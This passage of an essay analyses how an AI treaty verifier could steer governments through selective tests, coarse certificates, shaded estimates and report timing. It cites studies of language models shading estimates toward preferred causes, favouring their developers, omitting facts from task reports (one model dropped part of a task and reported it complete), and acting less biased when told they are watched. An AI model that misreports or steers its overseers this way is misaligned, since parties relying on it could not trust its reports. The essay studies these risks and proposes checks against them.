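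A mediator that partly shares A's interests can do better. Suppose it values the outcome at half of whatever territory A ends up with, minus 30 if there is a war. When B seems irresolute, the mediator expects 34 from telling the truth and 25 from lying. When B seems resolute, it expects 25 from telling the truth and 1 from lying. Telling the truth is better for the mediator in both cases, so A can believe it. The bias must not be too strong, because in Kydd's model an extreme partisan of A would hide B's resolve so that A wouldn't make concessions.

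Kydd illustrates the argument with two cases. In 1982 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, had an envoy warn Argentina's leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain, and Galtieri did not believe him. In 1999 Russia, which was friendly to Serbia, told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. The cases fit the claim that a warning is more credible from a friend than from a friend of the enemy. Neither case tests the more surprising claim about neutral mediators. Kydd also notes that another scholar disputes both Russia's sympathy for Serbia and the importance of the invasion threat.

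The mediator is tempted to lie only when its information is imperfect. If it were never wrong about B, A would always offer exactly enough, and telling the truth would be as safe as lying. An AI verifier might be almost that accurate about chip stocks. But it would be much more like the mediator in the example when judging a government's willingness to fight, which the government's files may not record.

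### What separates the two results

The most important difference is whether the mediator has committed to a strategy that the parties know. Hörner and colleagues assume that it has, and they acknowledge that a mediator unable to commit to giving up might do no better than direct talks. *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (2023) makes the same assumption, defining the value of mediation as how much a sender who cannot commit can gain from an uninformed third party who can. Kydd instead assumes that the mediator can say whatever suits it at the time. If the mediator in the example could commit to passing on its information truthfully, A would believe the mediator even though it cared only about peace.

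The human mediators in the laboratory behaved somewhat as Kydd would expect. When both players claimed to be strong, the mediators gave up only 36% of the time, compared with 50% for the computer, even though the experimenters paid them more for giving up than for making a proposal that a player refused.

A third result shows that two other assumptions differ. Fey and Ramsay study a mediator that learns only what the parties tell it, in disputes where each side's secret is its own cost of fighting or its resolve. They find that no such mediator, whatever its preferences or procedure, can achieve more than the parties could alone. Hiding a player's strength can make its opponent accept less because strength affects what the opponent would get from a war, but hiding a player's cost of fighting cannot, because that cost affects only the player's own payoff.

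| | How the mediator learns | What the secret is | Does a known rule bind it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hörner and colleagues | From the parties' reports | Strength | Yes | Hiding weakness can reduce the risk of war |
| Kydd | From its own sources | Cost of fighting | No | The parties disbelieve a mediator that wants only peace |
| Fey and Ramsay | From the parties' reports | Cost of fighting | With or without one | It does no better than direct talks |

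Fey and Ramsay's result casts doubt on ordinary go-betweens but not on a verifier, which reads records as well as asking questions. They cite Robert Gates's 1990 mission to India and Pakistan, where he shared findings from American intelligence and war games that neither side had. They also reanalysed data on several hundred disputes and found that mediators who only passed on information, without an outside source, had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended.

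### Binding an AI verifier to a published rule

An AI verifier trained to prevent war would be in the position of Kydd's peace-loving mediator. Each state would know that the verifier had a reason to exaggerate the other's resolve, and would discount its warnings. Making the verifier biased would not solve this, because it has to convince both states and would lose B's trust if it favoured A. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd, 2006) suggests another remedy, finding that a mediator's desire to keep a reputation for honesty can overcome limited bias or indifference. But such a reputation depends on statements that the parties can eventually check, and they may never learn whether most of a verifier's statements about secrets were true.

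A published rule is more promising. Kydd criticizes the models for treating the mediator as an automaton, but that description fits software fairly well. The parties could inspect a short program that turns findings into statements and confirm that the verifier runs it. The program could keep giving up on half the strong pairs however bad the consequences, which a human mediator would find hard.

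The rule would bind only the last step, though. A large trained model, which the parties could not check in the same way, would still determine what the records show. If the model were biased towards peace, it could pass a false finding to a program that applied the rule correctly. The optimal rule also uses chance. A strong state that received a 50–50 proposal therefore could not check that the verifier had applied the rule correctly without learning its opponent's report, which the rule is meant to keep secret.

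Even if the rule worked perfectly, somebody would have to write it, and different rules favour different states. In the numerical case, the rule that reveals everyone's strength gives a strong player 54 on average and a weak one 40. The rule that hides weakness gives the strong player 52.5 and the weak one 43.75. A state that knows it is strong would therefore prefer the first rule, even though it leads to more wars, and might reveal its strength by arguing for it. A fixed rule would take discretion away from the verifier but give it to whoever writes the rule, who decides how much risk of war to accept and who gains from the secrecy. The rule's writer could also build in a known amount of exaggeration, which economists study as Bayesian persuasion, the subject of the next section.

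### Answering a question and proposing terms

An AI verifier in the narrow sense only answers the compliance question and does not propose terms. It can withhold A's chip shortage without a lottery, because nobody asked about it. The argument for concealment also applies to this verifier, but the verifier does not have to decide in each case what to conceal.

Kydd's argument also applies to verifiers, with the direction of the lie reversed. A verifier trained to preserve the agreement would have a reason to overlook a small violation, because reporting it might end the agreement. If the parties expected this, they would learn little from a verdict of "complying". Leniency would also weaken deterrence, because failing to report a detected violation has the same effect as lowering Coe and Vaynman's τ, the probability that cheating comes to light. A useful verifier must therefore sometimes report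 a violation even when it expects the report to end the agreement, much as the optimal mediator must sometimes give up.

A verifier can easily become a mediator. It is unclear whether B's undeclared computing centre is allowed, so the verifier has to decide whether to mention it or ask B privately to declare it. The verifier starts to mediate if it suggests how B could word the declaration so that A would accept it.

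Unlike the mediator in the model, a verifier that did propose terms could check the players' strength for itself. With the same numbers, it would never need to give up and could keep the peace in every case, because no weak player could pretend to be strong. Secrecy would then affect only how the players divided the territory. If the verifier revealed everyone's strength, strong players would get 60 on average and weak ones 40. If it hid weakness as often as strong players would tolerate, by proposing 50–50 to three out of four mixed pairs, strong players would get 52.5 and weak ones 47.5. The verifier could therefore still shift each side's expected share by 7.5 points through what it chose to reveal.

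## Choosing what to report

A verifier that only answers the compliance question has less room to steer the parties than a mediator that proposes terms. A ban on lying would still leave it ways to mislead them. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), which classifies deception by language models, separates fabrication from omission and from "pragmatic distortion", meaning true statements that mislead through framing or selective emphasis. Economists have shown that a sender can steer even a reader who knows exactly how the sender selects its reports.

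### Steering with accurate reports

State A has to decide whether to retaliate against state B for breaking the training limit. Before the verifier reports, A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is cheating. A retaliates only if it thinks the chance is at least 50%, so without a report it does nothing. If the verifier reported exactly what it found, A would retaliate 20% of the time.

Suppose the verifier, or whoever controls it, wants A to retaliate as often as possible. The verifier publishes a rule and follows it. It reports "compliance not confirmed" whenever B is cheating and in a random quarter of the cases where B is honest. Otherwise it reports "compliance confirmed".

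| | "Confirmed" | "Not confirmed" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B is honest** | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **B is cheating** | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

When A reads "not confirmed", the chance that B is cheating is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5

That is just enough to make A retaliate, so A retaliates 40% of the time, twice the true rate of cheating.

A is right to believe each report. "Confirmed" means that B is certainly honest, and "not confirmed" means that the odds are even. A's belief that B is dishonest is 0 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in the other 40%, which averages to A's starting belief of 0.2. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) prove in *Bayesian Persuasion* that a sender can give a rational reader any spread of beliefs that averages to the reader's starting belief. Since A's behaviour changes only at 0.5, a sender that wants retaliation does best by bringing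 A's belief to exactly 0.5 in as many cases as possible and to 0 in the rest. If p is the starting belief and t is the level at which A acts, the sender can make A act in at most p/t of all cases, as long as p is below t. In the paper's example, a prosecutor persuades a judge who knows that 30% of defendants are guilty to convict 60% of them.

This inspection doesn't help A, which makes the right decision 80% of the time, as often as if it had ignored the verifier and never retaliated. With full reports, A would have been right every time. A also retaliates against an honest B one time in four, which weakens B's reason to stay honest.

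A verifier that preferred peace could also steer A. Suppose A starts out suspicious, with a belief of 0.7, and would retaliate without a report. The verifier could report "no violation found" in every honest case and in just under three-sevenths of the cheating ones. A's belief after that report would be slightly below 0.5, so A would hold back almost 60% of the time, compared with 30% if every report were accurate. If A started at 0.2, it would already be inclined to hold back, and the same verifier would do best to report nothing informative.

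A could defend itself by moving first. *Information Bargaining* (2025) attributes the sender's advantage partly to what the sender knows and partly to the fact that it proposes the rule before the reader can respond. If A committed to retaliating only when cheating was at least 90% likely, the formula would limit retaliation to about 22% of cases. But A would then have to hold back when the chance of cheating after a report was 80%, and its own generals might not believe that it would.

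This assumes that A knows the rule. If A wrongly thought that only one honest state in twenty received a "not confirmed" report, it would put the chance of cheating after such a report at 0.83 instead of 0.5. The verifier could then send that report far more often, at least until A noticed how many honest states A had punished.

### A certificate that reveals very little

A verifier might also use its reports to benefit itself. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies this possibility for commercial certifiers. In its model, sellers know the quality of their goods but buyers do not. A single certifier can discover the quality, and it announces in advance what it will reveal and what it will charge. Lizzeri shows that in a class of such markets, the certifier profits most by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimum standard, and that it can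 still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, goods cost nothing to make, and buyers pay the average quality they expect. The certifier sets a pass mark s. Goods that pass have an average quality of (1 + s)/2, and goods that fail have an average of s/2. The difference is always 1/2, so a seller that passes will pay up to 1/2 for the certificate, however low the pass mark is. Lowering the pass mark therefore adds customers without reducing the fee. With a pass mark close to 0, the certifier approves nearly everyone and collects about 1/2 per seller, which is the whole average value of the goods.

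Suppose the certifier instead revealed exact quality for a single fee t. A seller of quality q would pay only if q − t was at least the price of an uncertified good. If sellers above some cutoff pay, uncertified goods are worth half the cutoff on average, so the cutoff is 2t. The certifier earns t(1 − 2t) per seller. With the most profitable fee, 1/4, it earns 1/8, a quarter of what it earns by revealing almost nothing.

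In *Informative Certification*, Celik and Strausz (2026) analyze a version in which a good's value to buyers is the square of its expected quality. The certifier charges a fee of 1/4, and neither buyers nor sellers keep any of the gains. Celik and Strausz call such certification "purely rent-extracting". Lizzeri also found that competition among certifiers can restore full disclosure.

An AI verifier would probably not charge money, but a state could make concessions in return for a certificate. It would concede at most what it gains from its rivals treating it as certified rather than uncertified. If A would cut off chip exports worth $10 billion a year to B when B lost its certificate, B would accept any condition that cost it less than that. The conditions might include wider access to B's files, longer storage of its data, computing power for the verifier, or support for renewing the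 verifier's mandate. A very reliable state would concede as much as a barely compliant one and get less in return, because the certificate does not distinguish between them.

Lizzeri's result depends on buyers assuming the worst about anyone without a certificate. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) studies tests that sometimes produce no result, so that a missing certificate can have an innocent explanation, and finds that buyers then get some real information. In the simple case above, suppose one seller in five cannot get a certificate for reasons unrelated to quality. A pass mark near 0 now earns nothing, because uncertified goods are as good on average as certified ones. The most profitable pass mark rises to about 0.31, and the certifier's income falls from 0.5 to about 0.19 per seller. For a verifier, the innocent reasons might be a data centre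 under repair or a military site that the treaty exempts. Each exemption makes cheating easier to hide, but it also reduces what the verifier could demand for a certificate.

A treaty could also require the verifier to inspect every party without conditions, which a commercial certifier need not do. And the parties could refuse a demand together, because if nobody had a certificate, the lack of one would not count against any of them.

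The parties might not notice if the verifier revealed too little. *Coarse Grades* observes that certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory, which award a pass or fail, typically keep the exact results confidential, while the label that American law requires on large appliances gives exact energy use. A verifier has an excellent reason to report only a pass or fail, because the details are state secrets. But the parties would see the same report whether withholding the details protected them or made the certificate more valuable to its issuer.

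### Why honest parties may stay silent

Economists' standard reply to worries about selective reporting, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out in 1981, is that others can infer bad results from silence. Suppose five states have compliance records that deserve scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each can prove its score. If all stay silent, rivals assume the average, which is 3. The states with 4 and 5 therefore publish their proofs. The average of the silent states falls to 2, so the state with 3 publishes, and then the state with 2 does the same. Only the state with 1 stays silent, so its rivals can infer its score. Economists call this unravelling.

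Unravelling would defeat the persuasion scheme described above. Every honest state that received a "not confirmed" report would open its logs to A. Only cheaters would refuse, and A would retaliate 20% of the time.

The argument fails when the proof is itself a secret. B's logs could show that nobody had trained a large model at its undeclared computing centre, but they would also show what B's military does there. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, build a general model of such cases. A party with a record worth x, which would lose c by proving it, discloses only if x − c is at least P, the value that others assign to a silent party. In equilibrium that value is accurate on average:

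P = E(x | x < P + c)

If x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and c is the same for everyone, P equals c, and every party with a record below 2c stays silent. The cost of exposure, c, has the same effect as the fee for full disclosure in the certifier's case. If c is 0.2, parties with records below 0.4 stay silent. If c is 0.5 or more, nobody discloses.

Bertomeu and colleagues' main addition is the assumption that outsiders do not know c. A silent state may have a bad record or only secrets that are costly to reveal, and its rivals cannot tell which. The model treats a party with no evidence to show as having an infinite cost. When Bertomeu and colleagues fitted the model to company managers' earnings forecasts, the estimated costs were high on average and varied widely.

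They also show that a downside to disclosure doesn't always lead to silence, contrary to a common belief. If very bad outcomes are common enough, others think so badly of a silent party that it discloses despite the downside. This might help with the gravest suspicions about AI. If B's silence could mean a secret training run that would decide the rivalry, B might prefer to show its files. B is more likely to stay silent when the suspected violation is small compared with the secrets it would have to reveal to disprove it.

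People also draw weaker conclusions from silence than the theory assumes. *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (2025) reviews experiments in which sellers withheld bad news about quality and buyers inferred too little from the omission. In one experiment, buyers kept making this mistake even when buyers and sellers switched roles. Governments employ analysts to avoid such mistakes, but a verifier's silence would be especially hard to interpret. A useful verifier must keep many things secret from the parties, so A could not treat every omission as a warning.

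### Fixing the reporting rule by treaty

The parties could try to remove the verifier's discretion by writing the reporting rule into the treaty. For the training limit, the treaty might allow the verifier only three statements: "within the limit", "over the limit" and "unable to determine". It would also define which findings lead to each. The verifier could then no longer mark a quarter of honest states as unconfirmed, volunteer A's chip shortage, or attach its own conditions to a certificate.

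But the law already requires the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example to report the investigation's full outcome. The prosecutor steers the judge by choosing the investigation, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run. A verifier could do the same. Suppose that chip logs would settle whether B had broken the limit, while power readings look suspicious for every cheater and for the quarter of honest states that run other heavy workloads. A verifier that chose the power readings and reported them faithfully would make A retaliate 40% of the time, as before. It could even defend the choice by arguing that power readings are less intrusive.

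The parties would be even worse off if they could not see which tests the verifier had run. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, a seller privately chooses a test and can hide a bad result by claiming there was no result. The seller would gain nothing by preferring one test to another if buyers could always see the choice, but when it is hidden, the seller favours simple pass/fail tests that are too easy to pass. A treaty should therefore make the verifier list every test it ran, including inconclusive ones. Even that list could reveal secrets, since the choice of files to examine suggests what they contain.

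A treaty could also fix the tests, as the 1987 missile treaty did with its factory sensor. But a cheater who knows every test knows what to hide, and a fixed list would rule out an auditor like Forethought's, which chooses what to ask for next. Giving the verifier more freedom to investigate makes cheating harder, but also makes it easier for the verifier to steer the outcome.

The verifier has discretion over borderline findings even when the tests are fixed. To estimate the computation in a training run, it multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the hours they ran and the share of their capacity that the program used. The records may not show that share. B's run might come to 93% of the limit if the verifier assumes 35%, and 106% if it assumes 40%. An expert could defend either assumption, and the treaty's negotiators could not settle such questions in advance for every future chip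 and program.

Even if the parties ask for a probability instead of a verdict, the verifier could still change A's decision. A acts when the chance of cheating reaches 0.5, so the verifier could make A act by reporting 0.55 instead of 0.45. Nobody could show from one case that either number was wrong.

### Estimates that drift towards a preferred answer

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, tested whether language models shade their estimates in this way. They asked models for the most accurate estimate possible of quantities that are hard to check, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet in which an estimate above a threshold would send money to a good cause and one below it to a bad cause. In other runs, the researchers swapped the two causes. They set the threshold at the middle of each model's usual answers, so an unbiased model's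 estimates would send money to the good cause half the time.

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates that favored the good cause about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so about 58% of the time. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million giraffe spots, but the good cause required fewer than 40 million. It lowered its assumption from 450 spots per giraffe to 300 in several steps and finished at 36 million, while repeatedly calling its estimate honest. Gemini and Qwen models more often admitted in their reasoning that they were aiming for the good cause. A verifier could adjust the assumed share of chip capacity in a compliance check in the same way.

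The giraffe task is artificial, and Betley and colleagues note that many of the biases they found were small. In a more realistic test, Claude models rated the AI investment bubble less likely to burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, their developer, than when the user named another company. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) likewise found that some models play down controversies about their developer, though Claude models disclosed the conflict of interest in a small fraction of cases. A rival state would want to know whether a verifier built in the United States or China similarly favored its home country.

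### Experiments on what models leave out

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured omission more directly. They gave nine models 477 everyday computer tasks with some pressure to depart from the user's request, such as a failing tool or an order from a supposed authority. An AI judge compared each model's final report with the record of what the model had done. The share of misleading reports ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-6 Astra at 1.7%.

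Most of these reports contained false claims. Across all nine models, the judge classed 69 of about 4,080 assessed runs, or 1.7%, as concealment, meaning that the model left out an important fact it already knew. Claude Sonnet 4.5, assigned to add and remove songs on a playlist, made the additions but abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility for such work. It then marked the task complete and reported only the additions. The judge may have undercounted omissions, because finding one requires connecting what the model knew earlier with what it later left out. The experiment also covered only models' reports on their own work, whereas a verifier would report on other people's.

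Training can make a model mislead more often without making it less knowledgeable. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied shopping assistants trained on user satisfaction. When the information given to an assistant showed that a product lacked a feature the customer wanted, the assistant claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before this training and 67.9% after. The accuracy of the assistant's internal estimates of the truth did not fall to the same degree. The estimated harm to users from true but misleading statements also nearly doubled. The study used small Llama models that are now several generations old, but a verifier trained on the parties' satisfaction with its reports would face a similar incentive.

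Many omissions are not strategic. In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), models received instructions that contradicted a stored user preference. In 89.0% of 1,383 runs, the model did not mention the conflict or stop to ask about it. Most of the time it called a software tool, and the format of a tool call has no place for an explanation. A treaty that allowed the verifier only three fixed statements would create the same problem, because the verifier could not tell the parties that its evidence conflicted.

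*Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes a model advising a company whose chief executive would earn a bonus for meeting a profit target. The model's reasoning mentioned the bonus and added that it should not be the main consideration, but the explanation it delivered left the bonus out. The paper cautions that this omission alone does not establish concealment, because a shorter text always leaves things out.

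Selective reports could also become more effective with repetition, and a verifier would report to the same governments for years. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, had models argue for a position to another model, which rated its agreement from 1 to 7. DeepSeek-R1 raised the rating by 0.23 points with one message and by 1.27 over three rounds. Reinforcement learning that rewarded successful persuasion raised a small model's three-round gain from 0.21 to 0.38. The listeners were language models and the topics were debating questions, so the results are weak evidence of how much a verifier could sway a defence ministry.

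The parties could check an AI verifier in a way they can't check human inspectors, by running copies of it on the same records with the names of A and B exchanged, or with the consequences of each verdict reversed, and comparing the reports. Betley and colleagues found the bias in the giraffe estimates this way, and no single answer would have revealed it. The method detects only preferences somebody thinks to test for. It may also understate them, because the models in that experiment were less biased on average when they were told in a note that they were being evaluated.

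## Choosing when to report

A treaty that fixes the verifier's tests and the wording of its reports may still let the verifier choose when to issue them. That choice could determine whether a state can act on a report at all.

### A window for responding

Suppose state B starts a forbidden training run that will take 12 weeks. State A and its allies need 8 weeks to impose sanctions strong enough to stop the run, so A must hear about it by the end of week 4.

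The verifier notices suspicious power use at the end of week 2. If it takes one week to confirm what this means, A's sanctions are in place in week 11, but if it takes three, they are in place in week 13, after B has finished. An expert could defend either delay, and the two reports might have identical wording. A verifier that always reports too late also deters B no more than one that detects nothing.

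A late report could also change the kind of response. Suppose A could sabotage B's data centre after a week's preparation. A report in the first four weeks lets A choose between sanctions and sabotage, but a report between week 5 and week 11 leaves only sabotage. A verifier whose only goal was to prevent an attack would therefore report either early or after week 11, when B had practically won.

A can respond in time to a later report if it prepares in advance. If it could impose sanctions in 5 weeks instead of 8, a report as late as week 7 would still be in time.

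### What the date tells the reader

Readers also draw conclusions from when a report is made. *Not Only What but Also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2014) models a company manager who may learn several facts over two periods and wants a high share price in both. Investors have to guess what else the manager knows and is holding back. In equilibrium, they interpret a later disclosure more favourably, even though when the manager learns something is unrelated to the company's value.

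In that model the company's value stays the same, whereas a data centre can switch from lawful to forbidden use in a day. Kolb and Zhou (2026), in *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*, study a situation that switches between good and bad. A sender obtains one piece of proof at a random time and wants the reader to think well of the situation for as long as possible. If the proof is dated, the sender discloses good news at once and withholds bad news until it is too old to do harm.

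Suppose B's centre spends half its time on forbidden work in the long run. The chance that it is in lawful use a weeks after proof of forbidden use is

0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.1a))

The 0.1 measures how quickly the centre tends to switch. The chance that the centre is no longer in the state the proof showed is 0 when the proof is fresh, 25% after seven weeks and 38% after fourteen. A's opinion of B also falls as the silence continues, because A suspects that the verifier is hiding something. A verifier that wanted to protect B would wait to report until the news no longer lowered A's opinion of B. By then it might be too late for A to respond.

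If evidence is undated, the sender can pass off old good news as new, and it may hold bad news for much longer or never release it. A treaty should therefore require the verifier to date its evidence, although the verifier could still hold back bad news.

In both models, the reader doesn't know whether the sender has found anything, which fits a verifier well. The sender also cannot commit to a disclosure policy, which fits only if the treaty leaves the reporting date open.

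### Keeping a government waiting

A verifier that wanted to delay A's response could also promise to provide information later. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) studies a decision-maker choosing when to take an irreversible step, such as a regulator recalling a drug. The drug's maker wants the regulator to wait and controls which tests to run and when. If the maker can commit to a plan in advance, its best strategy is to promise a full answer at a later date.

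Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is cheating. Immediate sanctions are worth 10 to A if B is cheating and −10 if B is honest, or 2 on average. Each week of delay reduces the value of stopping a cheater by 1. If the verifier promises a full answer in t weeks, A expects 0.6 × (10 − t) from waiting, which is more than 2 for any delay of up to six weeks. At six weeks A expects 2.4, so it still prefers to wait but gains only 0.4 from the verifier's knowledge.

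If A doesn't trust the promise, the verifier has to release some information now. It could run a test that exposes a third of cheaters and finds nothing in all other cases. When the test finds nothing, which happens 80% of the time, the chance that B is cheating falls to 50%, and A no longer gains by imposing sanctions. A's average gain is 0.2 × 10 = 2, the same as without the test. When other news makes A suspicious again, the verifier can release a little more. Orlov and colleagues call this "pipetting". They find that it occurs when the two sides' interests differ widely, and that a promise of full disclosure is credible when those interests differ only slightly. In an earlier version of their paper, they note that even then the regulator sometimes regrets waiting too long.

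A sender that prefers early action has much less power. If the drug's maker wanted the regulator to act early and could not commit to staying quiet, the regulator would wait for the news it knew was coming, and the maker would end up disclosing everything at once. Rationing news therefore mainly helps a sender that wants delay. A verifier trained to preserve an agreement would probably be biased toward delay.

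These results depend on a decision-maker who expects to still be making decisions when the news arrives. Ely's *Beeps* (2017) analyses a sender that privately watches a changing situation and sends messages over time. Orlov and colleagues explain that Ely's receivers are short-lived, so promises of later news cannot influence them, and the sender does best by releasing information gradually. A government facing an election next month may resemble these receivers, while a defence ministry with a ten-year plan is closer to the regulator.

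In other models, the sender may need less than a binding promise. *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (2024) finds that a sender that likes delay can get the same result without committing in advance, although just telling the receiver to keep waiting may not be enough. In *Accelerator and Brake* (Chen and Liu, 2026), the sender wants the receiver to stop neither too early nor too late, and needs at most two disclosures to achieve this.

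Orlov and colleagues assume that the sender must disclose whatever it learns, so its power comes from choosing which tests to run. This assumption fits a verifier that decides which logs to read next while the parties see every result. A verifier that can also keep its results private can delay at least as much.

### Iraq in December 1998

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) oversaw Iraq's disarmament after the 1991 Gulf War. In November 1998 the United States and Britain called off air strikes when Iraq promised to cooperate fully with inspectors. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *UNSCOM Era Apparently Ended by American and British Bombardment* (1998), the two governments made clear they would strike without warning if UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq had broken its promise. The date of a negative report could therefore affect when the strikes began.

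- **24 November:** Butler told the Security Council to expect a report in "two or three weeks time", as Butler (1998), in *Letter dated 30 November 1998 from the Executive Chairman*, recalled. That meant between 8 and 15 December.
- **11 December:** Butler briefed American officials on his conclusions, according to Broder and Crossette (1998), in *With Advance Word on U.N. Report, Clinton Set Strikes in Motion*.
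- **13 December:** President Clinton, who already knew what Butler would report and when, secretly ordered a 72-hour countdown to air strikes.
- **15 December:** The Council received the report, which concluded that Iraq had not cooperated fully. The UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, offered the Council three options, one of which was to give Iraq more time.
- **16 December:** The strikes, called Operation Desert Fox, began at 10 p.m. London time. The Council was still discussing the report, as the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation, later recorded.

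Butler chose the date within the period he had announced. The date suited Washington, because Clinton was in the Middle East until 15 December and Ramadan was due to begin on 19 December. If the report had come a few days later, the United States would have had to strike during Ramadan or wait about a month.

Republicans accused Clinton of manufacturing a crisis to delay the House vote on his impeachment. In *Remarks on the Military Strikes on Iraq and an Exchange With Reporters*, Clinton (1998) denied this and said he based the timing on the need for surprise and on Ramadan. China's UN ambassador called UNSCOM's reports unfounded. Norm Dixon, in the left-wing Australian weekly Green Left, quoted Washington Post reports that American officials had tried to influence Butler's wording, which one official described as influence "at the margins". Butler replied that he had always planned to report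 that Monday or Tuesday, and that the report "danced to no one's tune".

The report probably did little to change Washington's view of Iraq. Officials told Broder and Crossette that they had known most of its contents for days or weeks, and American forces had been ready since the start of December. But the defence secretary, William Cohen, said the United States would not act until Butler had filed it. So the report helped set the day of the attack, and it became the main public justification. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, called it "damning", according to the Iraq Inquiry. A favourable report might have prevented the strikes, since the two governments had publicly tied them to Butler's findings. In the same week the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which handled the nuclear inspections, reported that Iraq had cooperated as much as the agency's work required.

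### Iran in June 2025

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its nuclear inspection agreement. Israel attacked Iran early the next morning.

The inspectors had little control over this date. On 21 November 2024 the Board passed a resolution, introduced by France, Germany, Britain and the United States, asking them for a comprehensive report by March 2025 "or at the latest by spring 2025" (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2024). Davenport's *Iran Activates Centrifuges After IAEA Rebuke* (2024) reported that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, had suggested such a report was unnecessary. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) reported that the same four governments drafted the June finding. Its text also supported the talks then under way between the United States and Iran (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards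 Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025).

Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baqaei, called Grossi's reports biased and said Israel had used the allegations as "a final pretext" for war. Grossi replied that it was "absolutely absurd" to treat an IAEA report as a green light for an attack (Stickings, 2025, *UN nuclear chief Grossi denies Iranian blame for war*). Days before the attack, he had told the Board only that the agency could not determine whether Iran's activities were peaceful.

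The finding almost certainly did not cause Israel's decision. People with knowledge of the matter told Shih, Strobel and Mekhennet (*Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year*) that senior Israeli officials had decided by March to strike by June at the latest, because Iran would rebuild its air defences later in the year. The risk that Iran would discover drones that Israel had smuggled into the country also influenced the date. Netanyahu said that the attack was first planned for late April, according to Ynetnews. But Israel used the finding afterwards to support its case, citing the Board's decision in a letter to the Security Council published by the United Nations.

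One Israeli official gave a reason much like A's problem with the training run. He feared Iran might start building a weapon without Israel noticing, and said, "There is no safety zone left." A state that doubts it will be warned in time may attack before there is anything to report.

Grossi could say that he had not meant to help an attack. An AI verifier that had read both governments' war plans would be in a harder position, because it might know that one government would strike within a day of the verifier's report. If so, it would know the consequences of its choice whether it reported on time or waited.

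### Fixed schedules and automatic release

The parties could agree in advance on when the verifier reports. Under a fixed schedule, it would report on set days whatever it had found. Under automatic release, every party would receive a finding as soon as the evidence passed a threshold set in the treaty. Either rule would stop the verifier from offering B another two weeks' delay in return for wider access, and would stop A from pressing for a report before a summit. If all parties received reports at the same time, none would have the four days' notice that Washington had in 1998.

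The reporting schedule has to leave A enough time to respond. Suppose A must learn of B's run within four weeks of its start, and the verifier collects data every four weeks and takes one week to analyse them. If B starts just after a collection, A learns of the run after five weeks, which is too late. Collecting every two weeks would cut the delay to three weeks. But if better software shortened B's run to ten weeks, A would have to know within two, and even this schedule would be too slow. Whoever wrote a slow schedule into the treaty could therefore delay A's warning as much as a verifier that withheld it for a time.

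States can also plan around a schedule. The Board asked for its report on Iran more than six months before the attack, but the early deadline did not prevent the accusation that the finding was a pretext.

Automatic release is faster but would report more false alarms. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 weekly checks cover a new violation by B. The software flags all five, plus about 20 (2%) of the other 995. A would then receive about 25 alarms, 20 of them false. If two more weeks of checking removed nine-tenths of the false alarms, A would receive about seven alarms, two of them false, but would lose half of its four-week window. The verifier could mark early alarms as unconfirmed so that A made only reversible preparations, but a government that wanted a pretext could still cite them.

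The rule would also warn the violator. If B learned of a finding when A did, it could move or destroy the remaining evidence before the verifier examined it. In 1998 Butler dropped some planned inspections because Iraq had evidently prepared the sites, and his team found one former security headquarters emptied.

Automatic release would also leave the verifier no time to ask B privately to declare its computing centre before telling A. Davenport's account of Iran in November 2024 illustrates what may be lost. Grossi proposed that Iran stop adding to its stock of uranium enriched to near weapons grade, and on 16 November the agency confirmed Iran's first steps toward this. Five days later the Board censured Iran over a separate investigation, and Iran ordered more centrifuges into operation. But the Western governments said that investigation had made no progress since June, and private talks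 can also be used to stall.

A compromise would be to set a deadline and penalise unnecessary delay before it. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) finds that stronger penalties can make companies disclose more before a mandatory date, at least when the legal thresholds are neither too high nor too low. Fines would mean little to an AI verifier, so the penalty would have to fall on its operator. To make delays provable, the verifier could publish an encrypted record of its findings every day, even when it had found nothing. An auditor could later open the records and see how long the verifier had held each finding. That would discourage delay, but A would learn of any delay only after the window had closed.

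Even if reports were released automatically, the verifier would have some control over the timing, because it could read the most revealing logs last or lower its estimate to keep it just below the threshold.

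## Giving advice whose grounds cannot be shown

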